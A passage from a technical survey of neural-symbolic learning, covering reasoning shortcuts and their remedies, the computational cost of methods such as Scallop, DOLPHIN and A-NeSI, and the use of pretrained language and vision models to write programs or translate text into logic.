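The network's reading of the 4 determines its readings of the other even digits. If it reads the 4 as a 5, for example, it must read the 6 as a 5 and the 8 as a 7. These readings all stay between 0 and 9 only if the 4 is read as a digit from 4 to 9, so there are six possibilities for the even digits. There are also six for the odd digits, which makes 36 ways to read the full set. One is correct and the other 35 are shortcuts. (The 2023 paper gives seven possibilities for each half, but only six satisfy all four sums.) In one of the shortcuts, the network swaps every digit with the one five places away: 0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on.

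For larger tasks, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides rsbench, a collection of test tasks with a program called countrss that counts the readings that fit the training answers. The program represents a reading as a table of zeros and ones that gives the network's output for each true value. It encodes the requirement that every training answer be correct as a logical formula over the table's entries, so each solution of the formula is a reading that fits. An exact count would usually take too long, so countrss estimates it with a solver whose error is small with high probability. Countrss assumes that the network processes objects separately. The designer also has to know which combinations of concepts occur in the training data, which may require labelling a sample.

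Sometimes it is enough to know whether any shortcut exists. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this question as a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for values that meet a set of conditions. A quick test is to swap two concept values and check whether every answer stays the same. If so, there is a shortcut, but there may be one even if no swap passes the test. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, swapping any two signs changes who wins some games, but a network that reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock still gets every result right.

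After training, the most direct check is to label the concepts in a sample of inputs and compare them with the network's outputs. A network with a shortcut may misread every image of a digit in the same way, so a few labelled images of each digit would reveal the error. A table of true against predicted values shows which concepts the network confuses. rsbench also measures *concept collapse*, which is 1 minus the share of possible concept values that the network ever outputs. If it outputs only three of the ten digits, collapse is 0.7. This measure doesn't detect shortcuts that only exchange values, such as the five-place swap, which has a collapse of 0 even though every reading is wrong.

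Without concept labels, a designer can train several networks from different random starts until each gives accurate answers, then compare their concepts. If one network labels a scene "red light" and another labels it "pedestrian", accurate answers evidently aren't enough to show which is right. The designer learns less from agreement, because all the networks may have found the same shortcut.

### What the remedies cost and guarantee

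| Remedy | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | labels for every combination of concepts, in the worst case | correct concepts, if the labels cover every combination |
| Prototypes | one or a few labelled examples per concept value | as good as full concept labels, if examples of each value cluster together |
| Extra tasks | more rules and more answer labels | excludes readings that fail any one task |
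| Edited rules | an expert's time | depends on the rule and the data |
| Reconstruction | a second network that redraws the input | excludes readings that merge two values |
| Separate processing | a way to divide the input into objects | excludes confusion between objects |
| Uncertainty-aware ensemble | several networks, often 5 to 10 | removes nothing, but can flag doubtful concepts |

Concept labels are the only remedy that works for every task, but a few may not be enough. In the driving example, labelling one of the three "stop" combinations cuts the number of readings that fit from 27 to 9, labelling a second cuts it to 3, and labelling the third leaves one. A flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misread the others. Separate processing helps, because a network that has learned to recognize a 4 in one pair will recognize it in every pair.

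Reconstruction, in which a second network redraws the image from the first network's reading, needs no labels. If the first network reads both a 4 and a 6 as 5, the reading doesn't determine which digit to draw, so the loss is high. On MNIST-EvenOdd, requiring a different reading for each digit eliminates 34 of the 36 possibilities. The correct reading and the five-place swap remain, and one labelled digit would distinguish them. A person could also give the learned concepts their correct names after training, which works for a swap but not when the first network has merged two values. According to the survey, reconstruction is impractical for driving images because a street scene is much harder to redraw than a digit.

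These counts describe what a perfectly trained network could learn, but real training can fall well short. Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, including an *entropy penalty*, which pushes the network to use all concept values about equally often across a batch of examples. The table gives the F1 score for the digits, in percent.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
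|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy penalty | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels on every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All three | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes, one label per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Labelling every 4 and 9 did not help DeepProbLog at all, although correct readings of those two digits, together with correct sums, determine all the others. With the same labels, Logic Tensor Networks in the 2023 experiments had an F1 score of 98.1% for the sums but 0.2% for the digits. The networks must therefore have kept misreading the labelled digits. Checking the network on a labelled sample is still necessary when only a few shortcuts remain.

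Prototypes did well with all three methods, and the labels alone do not explain the gain. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia instead used the same labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, to pretrain an ordinary network for DeepProbLog, the score was 55%. They proved that prototypes are as good as full concept labels if there is an example of every value. On Kand-Logic, the task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no example, and to 42% when two had none.

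Editing the rules can remove a shortcut without any labels. For example, a rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once makes it harder for a network to confuse pedestrians with red lights. If a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, a network that mistakes the pedestrian for a red light will report both colours and break the rule. This works only if the training data include such scenes, and a flexible network might still satisfy the rule by missing the green light as well. The rule for addition can't be edited in this way, because any change would make it something other than addition.

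Separate processing would also end the confusion between pedestrians and lights, if the traffic light and the person were first separated in the image. That requires object boxes or a detector, and the detector also makes mistakes. Separate processing is not enough when the training data leave out combinations. Every network in the 2023 tests on MNIST-EvenOdd processed its digits separately, but without a further remedy, the F1 scores for the digits were all below 1%.

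### Does adding products to sums leave one reading?

Training on an extra task means giving the same images a second rule and a second answer label, so any reading of the images has to fit both. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues return to the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, add the products of the same digits, 20 and 6, and state that only the intended reading remains.

If a network is trained on the sum and product of two pairs of digits, 4 and 5, and 3 and 2, it can fit the labels while misreading every digit. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 × 4 = 20 for the first pair, and 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 × 3 = 6 for the second. The sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers but not their order. The network can therefore swap the digits in either pair, both or neither, so four readings fit the labels.

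Products still help a lot, reducing 60 readings to 4. One more sum, 5 + 3 = 8, would leave only the correct reading, because the three wrong ones give 7 or 6. Without the products, that extra sum would leave six readings. Another of the survey's examples adds a test of whether the first digit is larger than the second. On its own, this comparison is less useful than the product, leaving 15 readings. But it supplies the order that the product lacks, so the sum, product and comparison together leave only one.

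The 2023 experiments with sums and products used different pairs: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Trained on sums alone, the three methods had F1 scores of about zero for the digits, because they learned the other reading that fits the sums, in which 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 0, 1 and 4. The scores were 38% to 78% with products alone and 98% to 100% with both. Here only the intended reading fits both tasks, because the pairs overlap. 0 appears with both 1 and 2, and a network that reads 0 and 2 both as 1 gets a product of 1 instead of 0.

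A second task that differs from the first may still not be enough, so the designer should count the readings again after adding it.

### Ensembles that show their doubt

When no practical remedy removes every shortcut, the system can still flag which concepts may be wrong, but a single network rarely does this. Suppose the task is XOR and the images show a 1 and a 0. Both "1 and 0" and "0 and 1" fit the answer, so a well-calibrated network would give each a probability of one half. But most concept extractors compute a separate probability for each image. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, all four combinations get a probability of one quarter, and the correct answer gets only one half. Training therefore pushes the network towards confidence in one reading, whether or not it is right.

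The bears method, described in the survey, trains several networks with an added loss term that encourages them to interpret the concepts differently. In the driving task, one network may label everything that stops the car as a red light, while another may label it as a pedestrian, and each can be confident and give correct answers. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence on those two concepts but high confidence on green lights, which the networks label the same way. A newer method, NeSyDM, gets a similar effect from a single network that predicts the concepts step by step, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones.

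This uncertainty can also help choose which concepts a person should label. According to the survey, choosing the concepts on which the networks disagree most takes fewer labels than choosing by the uncertainty of a single network. A designer with a small budget should first label concepts that would be dangerous to confuse with each other, such as pedestrians and red lights, before those that are less dangerous to confuse, such as red lights and stop signs.

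### Results on real driving images

BDD-OIA is a public collection of frames from driving videos. People labelled each frame with the actions available to the car (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and with 21 true-or-false concepts that give the reasons, such as a clear road or an obstacle. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on about 16,000 of these frames. Their rules link the concepts to the actions and exclude contradictions, such as moving forward and stopping at the same time.

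The rules allow many shortcuts. Under them, 280 combinations of concepts mean "stop" and seven mean "move forward". A network that predicts the concepts together can therefore fit these two actions in 280²⁸⁰ × 7⁷ ways, a number with 692 digits. The table gives F1 scores on test frames, in percent.

| Training of DeepProbLog | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
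| Answer labels and entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Answer and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Answer labels, concept labels and entropy penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by three. A developer who compared only action scores would choose the second system, even though its concept score is much lower than that of any system trained with concept labels. The loss in action score is plausible because a network trained without concept labels may use any combination of concepts that produces the right action. For some actions, the networks trained only on answers gave the same combination of concepts for every scene.

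The improvement required about 336,000 labels, 21 for each of 16,000 frames. Even those labels did not correct the concepts needed for turning left. Annotators had marked these concepts as absent in many frames, and every version of the system learned to predict their absence.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tried prototypes on the same collection with only 126 labelled frames, or 2,646 concept labels. DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 8% to 16%, but the rise is uncertain because results varied by about 15 points between runs. These scores are also not comparable with those from 2023, when the baseline was much higher, at 39.4%. Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, a drop much larger than the variation between runs. With this few labels, the network stopped merging most of the concepts but still got most of them wrong.

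## Keeping the computation affordable

Training on answer labels saves annotators work but requires more computation. For each example, the exact loss adds up the probability of every concept assignment that yields the labelled answer. Two digits that sum to 8 have nine such assignments, and four digits that sum to 18 have 670. A brute-force search for them must check 10,000 assignments for four digits and 10^15 for fifteen. Training also has to recompute the sum at every step because the network's probabilities keep changing.

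### Adding one digit at a time

For addition, the program never needs to list the assignments. Take the two images from the earlier worked case, where the sum is 6 with probability 0.28, 8 with probability 0.54 and 10 with probability 0.18. Now add a third image, which the network reads as a 3 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1. The total can reach 11 from a 6 followed by a 5, or from an 8 followed by a 3:

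0.28 × 0.1 + 0.54 × 0.9 = 0.514.

Listing the assignments gives the same result. The readings 3-5-3, 5-3-3 and 3-3-5 have probabilities of 0.378, 0.108 and 0.028. The step-by-step method handles the first two together, because both add up to 8 after two images.

This avoids little work here, but it avoids much more as the number of digits grows. After k digits there are only 9k + 1 possible totals, so adding the next digit takes 10 × (9k + 1) multiplications. Four digits take 570 multiplications in total, and fifteen take 9,590. The result is exact, and backpropagation can run through the same steps.

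The method works because later steps depend on the earlier digits only through their running total. A running maximum or count would work equally well for other rules. Sudoku has no such compact summary. Each digit belongs to a row, a column and a box, so a program that checks the grid cell by cell must track which digits have appeared in each, and the number of possible records becomes enormous. In *A-NeSI*'s test of whether a grid of handwritten digits is a valid Sudoku, exact computation finished on 4-by-4 grids but timed out on 9-by-9 ones.

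No known method of weighted model counting is fast for every rule. If a formula has n true-or-false concepts, each independently true with probability one half, multiplying the probability that the formula holds by 2^n gives the number of assignments that satisfy it. A fast general method could therefore count the solutions of any logical formula, which is harder than finding out whether it has one. This counting problem is *#P-complete*, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

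### Compiling the rules once

A program can convert the rules into a circuit before training and reuse the circuit with new probabilities at each step. This is *knowledge compilation*. For the rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", the circuit can check for a pedestrian first. If there is one, the car stops and the light makes no difference. Otherwise the answer depends on the light. With probabilities of 0.2 for the pedestrian and 0.9 for the light, the car stops with probability

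0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92.

With twenty hazards in the rule, the circuit would need only twenty such checks, although more than a million combinations would mean "stop".

Compiling to a circuit introduces no error, and evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size. But building it can take exponential time and memory, and the finished circuit can be exponentially large.

General-purpose software can also be slow on small problems. *Scallop* (2023), which describes the Scallop programming framework, reports that DeepProbLog took 40 days to process 4,000 sums of four digits, or about 14 minutes per sum. A plain loop over all 10,000 combinations of digits would take well under a second, so nearly all of the time must have gone into searching for proofs and compiling them. Large speed-ups over DeepProbLog therefore partly reflect its slow implementation.

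### Keeping only the most probable proofs

In Scallop, a *proof* is a set of concept values that is enough to derive an answer. Scallop keeps only the k most probable proofs for each intermediate result and runs weighted model counting on them. In the three-image example, k = 1 keeps only 3-5-3 and gives the sum 11 a probability of 0.378. The probability rises to 0.486 with k = 2 and to the exact value, 0.514, with k = 3.

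Training time depends heavily on k. For sums of four digits, one pass through the training data took 77 seconds with k = 3 and 72 minutes with k = 10. *Scallop* recommends k = 3 as a good compromise.

The error is an underestimate, and it is worst early in training. An untrained network gives all 670 readings of a sum of four digits about the same probability, so keeping only three discards more than 99% of the total probability and trains the network towards three arbitrary readings. Naik, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Dolphin* with their own version of the method. On sums of fifteen digits, accuracy stayed at about 10% for k = 1, 3, 5 and 7. On handwritten formulas of up to 19 symbols, where the label is the formula's value, accuracy rose from 9% with k = 1 to 99% with k = 3. The formulas probably fared better because some are very short, and the value of a short formula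 nearly determines its symbols.

### Sampling

*Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents ISED, a method that, like REINFORCE, only needs to run the reasoner forwards. For each training example, ISED works as follows.

1. The network assigns probabilities to the concepts.
2. ISED draws concept assignments from these probabilities, 100 by default, and runs the program on each.
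3. It groups the samples by the answer they produced and combines their probabilities into an estimate for each answer.
4. It compares these estimates with the label and adjusts the network.

REINFORCE scores each sample separately as right or wrong, while ISED uses the probabilities of all the samples together. This helped ISED on sums of eight digits, where it reached 87% accuracy with 80 samples per example, compared with 8% for REINFORCE.

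The estimate leaves out any assignment that ISED doesn't draw. In the three-image example, 100 samples would miss the reading 3-3-5 about 6% of the time, too rarely to matter much. With sixteen digits, ISED's accuracy fell to 6% with 160 samples and was only 8% with 1,600. Even an untrained network would hit a typical sum of sixteen digits about 3% of the time, so the samples must have included correct sums. The problem is probably that a correct sum gives very little information about any one of the sixteen digits. IndeCateR+, a sampling method designed for many inputs, reached 84% with 1,600 samples, so low accuracy is not inherent to sampling.

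Sampling lets the reasoner be any program, even a call to a language model. In one task, a network described the shape, edge and texture of a leaf, and GPT-4 named the species. At 100 calls per example, one pass through the 330 training images would take 33,000 calls, unless the system stored and reused the answers for descriptions it had already tried.

### Batching on graphics processors

Graphics processors are fast when they apply the same arithmetic to many numbers at once, but a symbolic program may branch differently for each input. Naik, Liu and colleagues designed their framework, DOLPHIN, around the fact that much of the symbolic work is the same for every example. When the task is to add two digits shown in images, for instance, 3 plus 5 is 8 whatever the images look like. DOLPHIN therefore works out the 100 possible sums once per batch on the ordinary processor, then multiplies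 the probabilities for all 64 examples in the batch at once on the graphics processor. On handwritten formulas, this cut the time for the symbolic part of a forward pass from 497 seconds to 89.

Logic Tensor Networks puts everything on the graphics processor, including a table of every possible assignment of values to the digits. For ten digits, the table has 10^10 entries. At four bytes each, they would fill 40 gigabytes for a single example, and the card used in the test had 11 gigabytes. DOLPHIN adds one digit at a time, so it never stores more than 91 possible totals for ten digits.

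The table gives total training time in seconds. ISED did not learn the longer sums well, so its times there are for unsuccessful training.

| Digits in the sum | DOLPHIN | Logic Tensor Networks | IndeCateR+ | ISED | Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54 | 93 | 417 | 300 | 924 |
| 10 | 105 | out of memory | 386 | 2,170 | 3,420 |
| 15 | 157 | out of memory | 548 | 9,800 | 7,410 |

DOLPHIN's speed advantage was smaller on tasks that required more neural computation. In the hardest version of Pathfinder, where the system must determine whether dashed lines connect two dots in an image, DOLPHIN trained for 5.5 hours and Scallop for about 32.

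DOLPHIN's fast way of combining probabilities can change the result, though batching does not. It multiplies for "and" and adds for "or", which is correct only if the conditions joined by "and" are independent and those joined by "or" cannot both be true. Sums of separate images meet both requirements, but a rule that uses the same image twice does not. If the network reads an image as a 3 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, the chance that the digit equals itself should be 1, but DOLPHIN computes 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Its top-k version avoids this error by recording which concept values each proof uses. However, it still adds the probabilities of overlapping proofs, so "pedestrian or red light" comes to 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, which it caps at 1. The true value is 0.92.

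### Learning to imitate the reasoner

A-NeSI replaces the computationally intensive sum with a second neural network, the *prediction network*, which learns to estimate the probability of each answer from the concept probabilities. Training this network requires no labelled data. A-NeSI generates concept probabilities, draws an assignment from them, runs the rules on it and trains the prediction network to predict the resulting answer. It then trains the concept extractor on the real examples by passing the error back through the prediction network.

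Any mistake in the prediction network biases the training of the concept extractor, and more data for the extractor will not remove that bias. The effect was mild when A-NeSI added two 15-digit numbers. It got 76% of the sums right, about what one would expect from a digit reader with 99% accuracy reading thirty digits. But this test is less demanding than it looks, because an exact method can add column by column, with a carry of 0 or 1, using at most 200 combinations per column and no more than 3,000 in total.

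Path planning is a better test, because the easiest route depends on the whole map. The network had to learn how hard each tile is to cross from images of maps in the video game Warcraft, with only the easiest route as a label. A-NeSI found that route in 95% of 12-by-12 maps but only 17% of 30-by-30 maps. Combining it with a form of REINFORCE, which is noisy but unbiased, raised the average on 30-by-30 maps to 68%. Six of the ten runs reached at least 93%, while the others stayed near 25%.

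### CLIPPER: discarding unlikely combinations

CLIPPER removes label combinations that conflict with how similar the images are. It works on one batch at a time and matches each image with its nearest neighbour, using an encoder that is either pretrained or still in training. An optimization solver then chooses which matches to use so as to discard as many combinations as possible while keeping at least one per example.

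Naik and colleagues tested the engines on 16 benchmarks that involved finding the sum or maximum of several images, evaluating formulas, answering questions about photographs, and matching game videos to descriptions of the action. The table gives the largest gain for each engine.

| Engine | Task | Accuracy without CLIPPER | With CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scallop | choosing the description of a video | 26.4% | 74.9% |
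| DOLPHIN | choosing the description of a video | 33.9% | 86.6% |
| ISED | sums of four labelled photographs | 25.7% | 41.6% |

The video results come from single runs. The paper's abstract gives ISED's largest gain as 8%, but the detailed results show 16 percentage points. Gains were much smaller where the engines already did well. With all the MNIST training data, Scallop's accuracy on sums of three digits rose from 99.1% to 99.2%, and on the same task with photographs it fell by as much as one percentage point.

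CLIPPER added at most about a second to each pass through the data, which was up to 19% of DOLPHIN's running time and up to 6% of Scallop's. In tests on sums of three digits, it removed around a fifth of the combinations and kept the correct one for 89% to 96% of examples. For the remaining examples, it removed the correct combination and left the network only wrong ones to learn from.

Removing a fifth of the combinations barely reduces the computation when their number grows tenfold with each digit. CLIPPER also has to start from a list of combinations, which Naik and colleagues had to sample for their largest tasks. CLIPPER therefore mainly helps training get more out of each answer label by making the label less ambiguous, and it has to be combined with one of the other methods to keep the computation manageable.

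### How much faster can training get?

Speeding up the rules leaves the time for the neural network unchanged. If the rules take half of the running time, even an infinitely fast reasoner could only halve the total. This limit affected *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025), a system that runs Scallop's rules entirely on a graphics processor. Training time on Pathfinder fell from 41 hours to 32. Across four training tasks, the speed-up ranged from 1.2 to 16 times, and it was large for a maze game in which planning a safe path takes far more computation than recognizing the enemies.

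Lobster keeps only one proof per result in all of these training tasks, because proofs of a fixed size suit the hardware. It gives the same results as Scallop when Scallop also keeps one proof, so the speed-up does not reduce accuracy further, but the error from discarding the other proofs remains.

A designer can time the network and the reasoner separately on a few batches to find out which one to speed up. If the network takes most of the time, a smaller network or fewer passes through the data will save more time than a faster reasoner.

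### The cost of each answer

Training happens once, but the finished system must compute an answer every time someone uses it. A network trained with semantic loss answers without running a reasoner. A system that keeps its rules can avoid the sum by taking the most likely value of each concept and running the rules once. A-NeSI reached its 76% accuracy on 15-digit numbers this way. When its prediction network gave the answer instead, accuracy was between 55% and 62%, so the approximation was good enough for training but not for answering.

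Running the rules once, on the most likely value of each concept, can be dangerous when many small risks add up. Suppose a car must stop for any of ten hazards and the network gives each a probability of 0.2. Each hazard is most likely absent, so the car drives on. But if the hazards are independent, the probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Here the system should compute the full probability, which takes only ten steps with a compiled circuit.

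Exact probabilities are not always practical at this stage either. When Biberstein and colleagues used ProbLog, which computes them exactly, to predict how RNA molecules fold, every run reached the two-hour time limit. Lobster, with one proof per result, was often a hundred times faster than Scallop, although it was 40% slower on the shortest molecule.

In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much time the neural and symbolic parts of a system each take to produce an answer. They ran six systems, five of them built around a language model, on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card.

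| System | Task | Neural share of time | Symbolic and probabilistic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-G | filling gaps in a text under constraints | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| AlphaGeometry | proving geometry theorems | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| R²-Guard | detecting unsafe content | 37.3% | 62.7% |
| NeuroPC | classification | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| GeLaTo | writing text under constraints | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| LINC | logical deduction | 65.2% | 34.8% |

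With a smaller language model, symbolic reasoning becomes the bottleneck. When Wan and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter model in GeLaTo and LINC, accuracy stayed about the same, but the symbolic share of the computation rose to 69.0% and 65.5%, respectively.

The symbolic half takes so long because it is poorly suited to the hardware. In AlphaGeometry, it does 19.3% of the arithmetic but takes 63.8% of the time, so each operation takes about seven times as long as in the neural half. The card's arithmetic units were 98% busy during matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, but only 29% busy during logic operations. A reasoner reads from scattered places in memory and spends much of its time waiting for data.

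The imbalance can be even greater, as in NVSA, a system that solves visual pattern puzzles. *CogSys* (2025) reports that NVSA's symbolic part took 87% of the time but did only 19% of the arithmetic, and that the system took about five times as long on 3-by-3 puzzles as on 2-by-2 ones. *NSFlow* (2025) cites measurements of NVSA and three similar systems on four devices, from a 4-watt chip to a 250-watt graphics card, and none was fast enough for real-time use. A faster neural network would not have fixed this, because the symbolic part cannot start until the network has finished and then takes most of the time.

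Wan and colleagues propose a dedicated chip for the symbolic and probabilistic work, to run alongside a graphics processor. They report answers 12 to 50 times faster than on desktop and embedded graphics processors, at 0.8 seconds per task and about 2 watts. Ctrl-G took more than five minutes per task on a desktop card, so even with a fifty-fold speed-up it would take about six seconds, too slow for an interactive text editor.

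## Using pretrained models in place of new labels

A designer can avoid much of the labelling and training by starting with a pretrained model, a large network that someone else has trained on broad data. Many of these models follow *prompts*, which are instructions in ordinary language. In a neural-symbolic system, a pretrained model can identify concepts in the input, translate a request into a program or logical formula, or draft the rules. A misidentified concept affects answers about one input and a mistranslated request affects one answer, but a wrong rule can affect every answer the system gives.

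### From a question to a running program

NS-VQA needed 270 program labels before its parser could translate CLEVR's questions. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) replaced the trained parser with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Its system, VisProg, gives GPT-3 a few questions with hand-written programs, then a new question, and GPT-3 writes a program for it. The programs can call 20 modules, including an object detector, an image cropper and a Python calculator. For GQA, the large test on photographs, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote 31 example programs.

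*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) gives Codex, a code-writing model, a description of the available functions and lets it write ordinary Python. One example pairs a photograph of two children and eight muffins with the question of how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair.

| Step in the program | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `find("muffin")` | GLIP, a pretrained object detector, marks the muffins | 8 regions |
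| `find("kid")` | GLIP marks the children | 2 regions |
| `len(muffins) // len(kids)` | Python divides and drops any remainder | 4 |

Nobody labelled muffins for this task or wrote a rule that "fair" means an equal split. If GLIP missed a muffin, the program would return 7 // 2 = 3, which is wrong. If it detected a ninth muffin that wasn't there, 9 // 2 would still give 4, so the answer would be right even though the count was wrong. If it found no children, Python would stop with a division-by-zero error, and the user would at least see that something had failed.

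The table compares both systems with their main vision model used alone and with a network trained for the task.

| System | Task | Accuracy | Vision model alone | Network trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisProg | GQA, on a sample of questions | 50.5% | 47.8% | – |
| VisProg | NLVR, statements about pairs of photographs | 62.4% | – | 76.3% |
| ViperGPT | GQA | 48.1% | 44.7% | 72.1% |
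| ViperGPT | RefCOCO, finding a described object | 72.0% | 55.0% | 94.0% |

Writing programs scored 3 to 17 points higher than using the vision models alone, but networks with task-specific training were still 14 to 24 points ahead.

Because VisProg's programs are readable, Gupta and Kembhavi could inspect about 100 cases per task to find out why it failed. On GQA, wrong programs were the leading source of error and affected 16% of cases. On NLVR, the vision model was the larger problem, and they estimated that a better one could improve performance by up to 24%. Users could also reword an instruction after looking at the trace, for example by replacing "item" with "kitchen appliance". On a task of naming people and objects in photographs, such changes raised the F1 score from 63.7% to 75.7%.

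VisProg and ViperGPT write a new program for every question, so nobody can check them all in advance. Several successors try to reuse programs. According to *VisualCoding* (2026), TVP turns successful programs into tested tools for later programs. VisualCoding itself uses labelled examples to refine one program for a whole family of tasks, then freezes it. This requires some labels again, but the designer has just one program to inspect. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) focuses on counting and filtering objects, where exact operations help most. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) instead turns the output of vision tools into structured cues and leaves the reasoning to a language model. By the criterion of Mättas and colleagues, that probably isn't a neural-symbolic system unless a solver or program also executes or checks the result.

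### Translating text for a solver

A language model can also translate a written problem into logic. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) does this for puzzles such as ordering five books on a shelf. The language model represents each book's position as a variable from 1 to 5 and turns "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" into `blue_book > yellow_book`. A solver finds the positions that satisfy all the constraints, and a last step converts the result into an answer. If the solver can't run the translation, Logic-LM uses the language model's step-by-step reasoning instead.

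A later system, Draft-and-Prune, adds checks on the meaning of the translation. The table gives accuracy with GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023. Both solver-based systems use the same fallback.

| Test | GPT-4 reasoning step by step | Logic-LM | Draft-and-Prune |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, artificial deduction problems | 98.8% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| ProofWriter, deduction from facts and rules | 68.1% | 79.7% | 98.3% |
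| LogicalDeduction, ordering puzzles | 75.3% | 87.6% | 99.5% |
| AR-LSAT, law school admission puzzles | 35.1% | 43.0% | 80.7% |

On PrOntoQA, adding a solver made GPT-4 worse. Every translation ran, but about one in six led to the wrong answer, so many did not match the meaning of the text. On AR-LSAT, only 32.6% of the translations ran, and 60% of those gave the right answer. Sending the solver's error messages back to GPT-4 raised the share that ran to 39.8%, but their accuracy fell to 58.8%. Error messages can identify invalid syntax but not a wrong meaning, as in one case where GPT-4 confused "above" and "below" and reversed a constraint.

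In *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts several plans in ordinary language and writes a program from each. Each multiple-choice question has exactly one correct option, so the system discards any program that allows none or several. It then chooses an answer by vote among the remaining programs. Without the fallback, this scored 78.4% on AR-LSAT, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier solver-based method with GPT-4 and 19.6% for Logic-LM. Ni and colleagues also found annotation problems in AR-LSAT, so a perfect system might score below 100%.

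The check works only when the designer knows how many answers there should be, which is rare outside exams. It also misses a reversed constraint that still leaves exactly one option. Current language models translate better than GPT-4 did, so they may benefit less from the check.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks each translation against the sentence itself. It derives the sentence's possible readings from a hand-built English grammar, without a language model. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book, not necessarily the same one, or that there is one book they all read. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to one of the readings. FOL-Proof accepts the formula if it finds a match, rejects it if it has searched every reading and found none, and otherwise abstains.

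FOL-Proof abstained on some reasoning problems, but every final answer was correct on the rest. It would probably abstain more often with contracts or medical notes than with the simple sentences in these tests. It also accepts either reading of an ambiguous sentence, so it can approve "one book that they all read" when the writer meant that each person read a book, possibly a different one. With feedback from FOL-Proof, a language model repaired 22.8% of faulty translations, up from 4.8%. Showing the model the closest valid reading raised the share to 62.6%.

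*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists errors that a reviewer checking translations by hand can look for, including "and" in place of "if", a lost "not", "some" in place of "all", and a reversed condition. For example, reversing "if the light is red, the car stops" gives "if the car stops, the light is red". When there are several sentences, the reviewer should also look for statements that the model invented, left out or made contradictory.

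### Drafting the rules

Drafting a set of rules is harder than translating a single sentence, because a text leaves many of its assumptions unstated. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, identifies the translation of legal text into formal rules as the main bottleneck. Language models' translations remained incomplete or incorrect even when the prompt told the models to list their assumptions. The models were more accurate than a solver, but partly because they relied on assumptions that the text did not support.

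Suppose a bylaw bans vehicles from a park and someone rides a motorcycle there. A solver can't conclude that the rider broke the bylaw unless a rule states that a motorcycle is a vehicle. A language model might add that rule without marking it as an addition, which would be harmless here. If it also added a rule that a bicycle is a vehicle, that rule would settle a question that a court might need to decide.

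Because the designer needs the rules only once, an expert can read every line, which is impractical for thousands of translated questions. The expert should mark each rule as stated in the source or added as an assumption, then run the rules on cases with known answers, including exceptions. The expert should also review any concepts the model proposes, since some may be impossible to detect in the input.

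### Should prompting replace trained perception?

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should usually stop training concept extractors from scratch. Its approach keeps the symbolic program and prompts a pretrained model, also called a foundation model, to supply the concepts. The paper compares this approach with Scallop and ISED, two systems trained on answer labels. The table gives the best result of each kind.

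| Task | Trained | Prompted | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% | GPT-4o |
| Handwritten formula with three digits | 96.6% | 71.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Family relations in a written story | 40.0% | 79.0% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| CLEVR questions | 75.0% | 90.0% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Plant species from a leaf | 82.3% | 50.9% | GPT-4o |

The prompts contained only five labelled examples for the digits and 17 for the three leaf concepts together. Larger models generally did better, and the models compared here are now well out of date, so the prompted scores would probably be higher today.

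The CLEVR result is weaker support for prompting than it looks. Scallop's 75.0% is a low baseline, because the Concept Learner had reached 98.9% in 2019 with a tenth of the training images. Pretrained models may also have been trained on CLEVR, whose images and questions have been public for years. On the digit task, a sum of five digits is correct 86% of the time if each digit is read with about 97% accuracy. The trained network needed about 99.5% accuracy per digit to reach its score.

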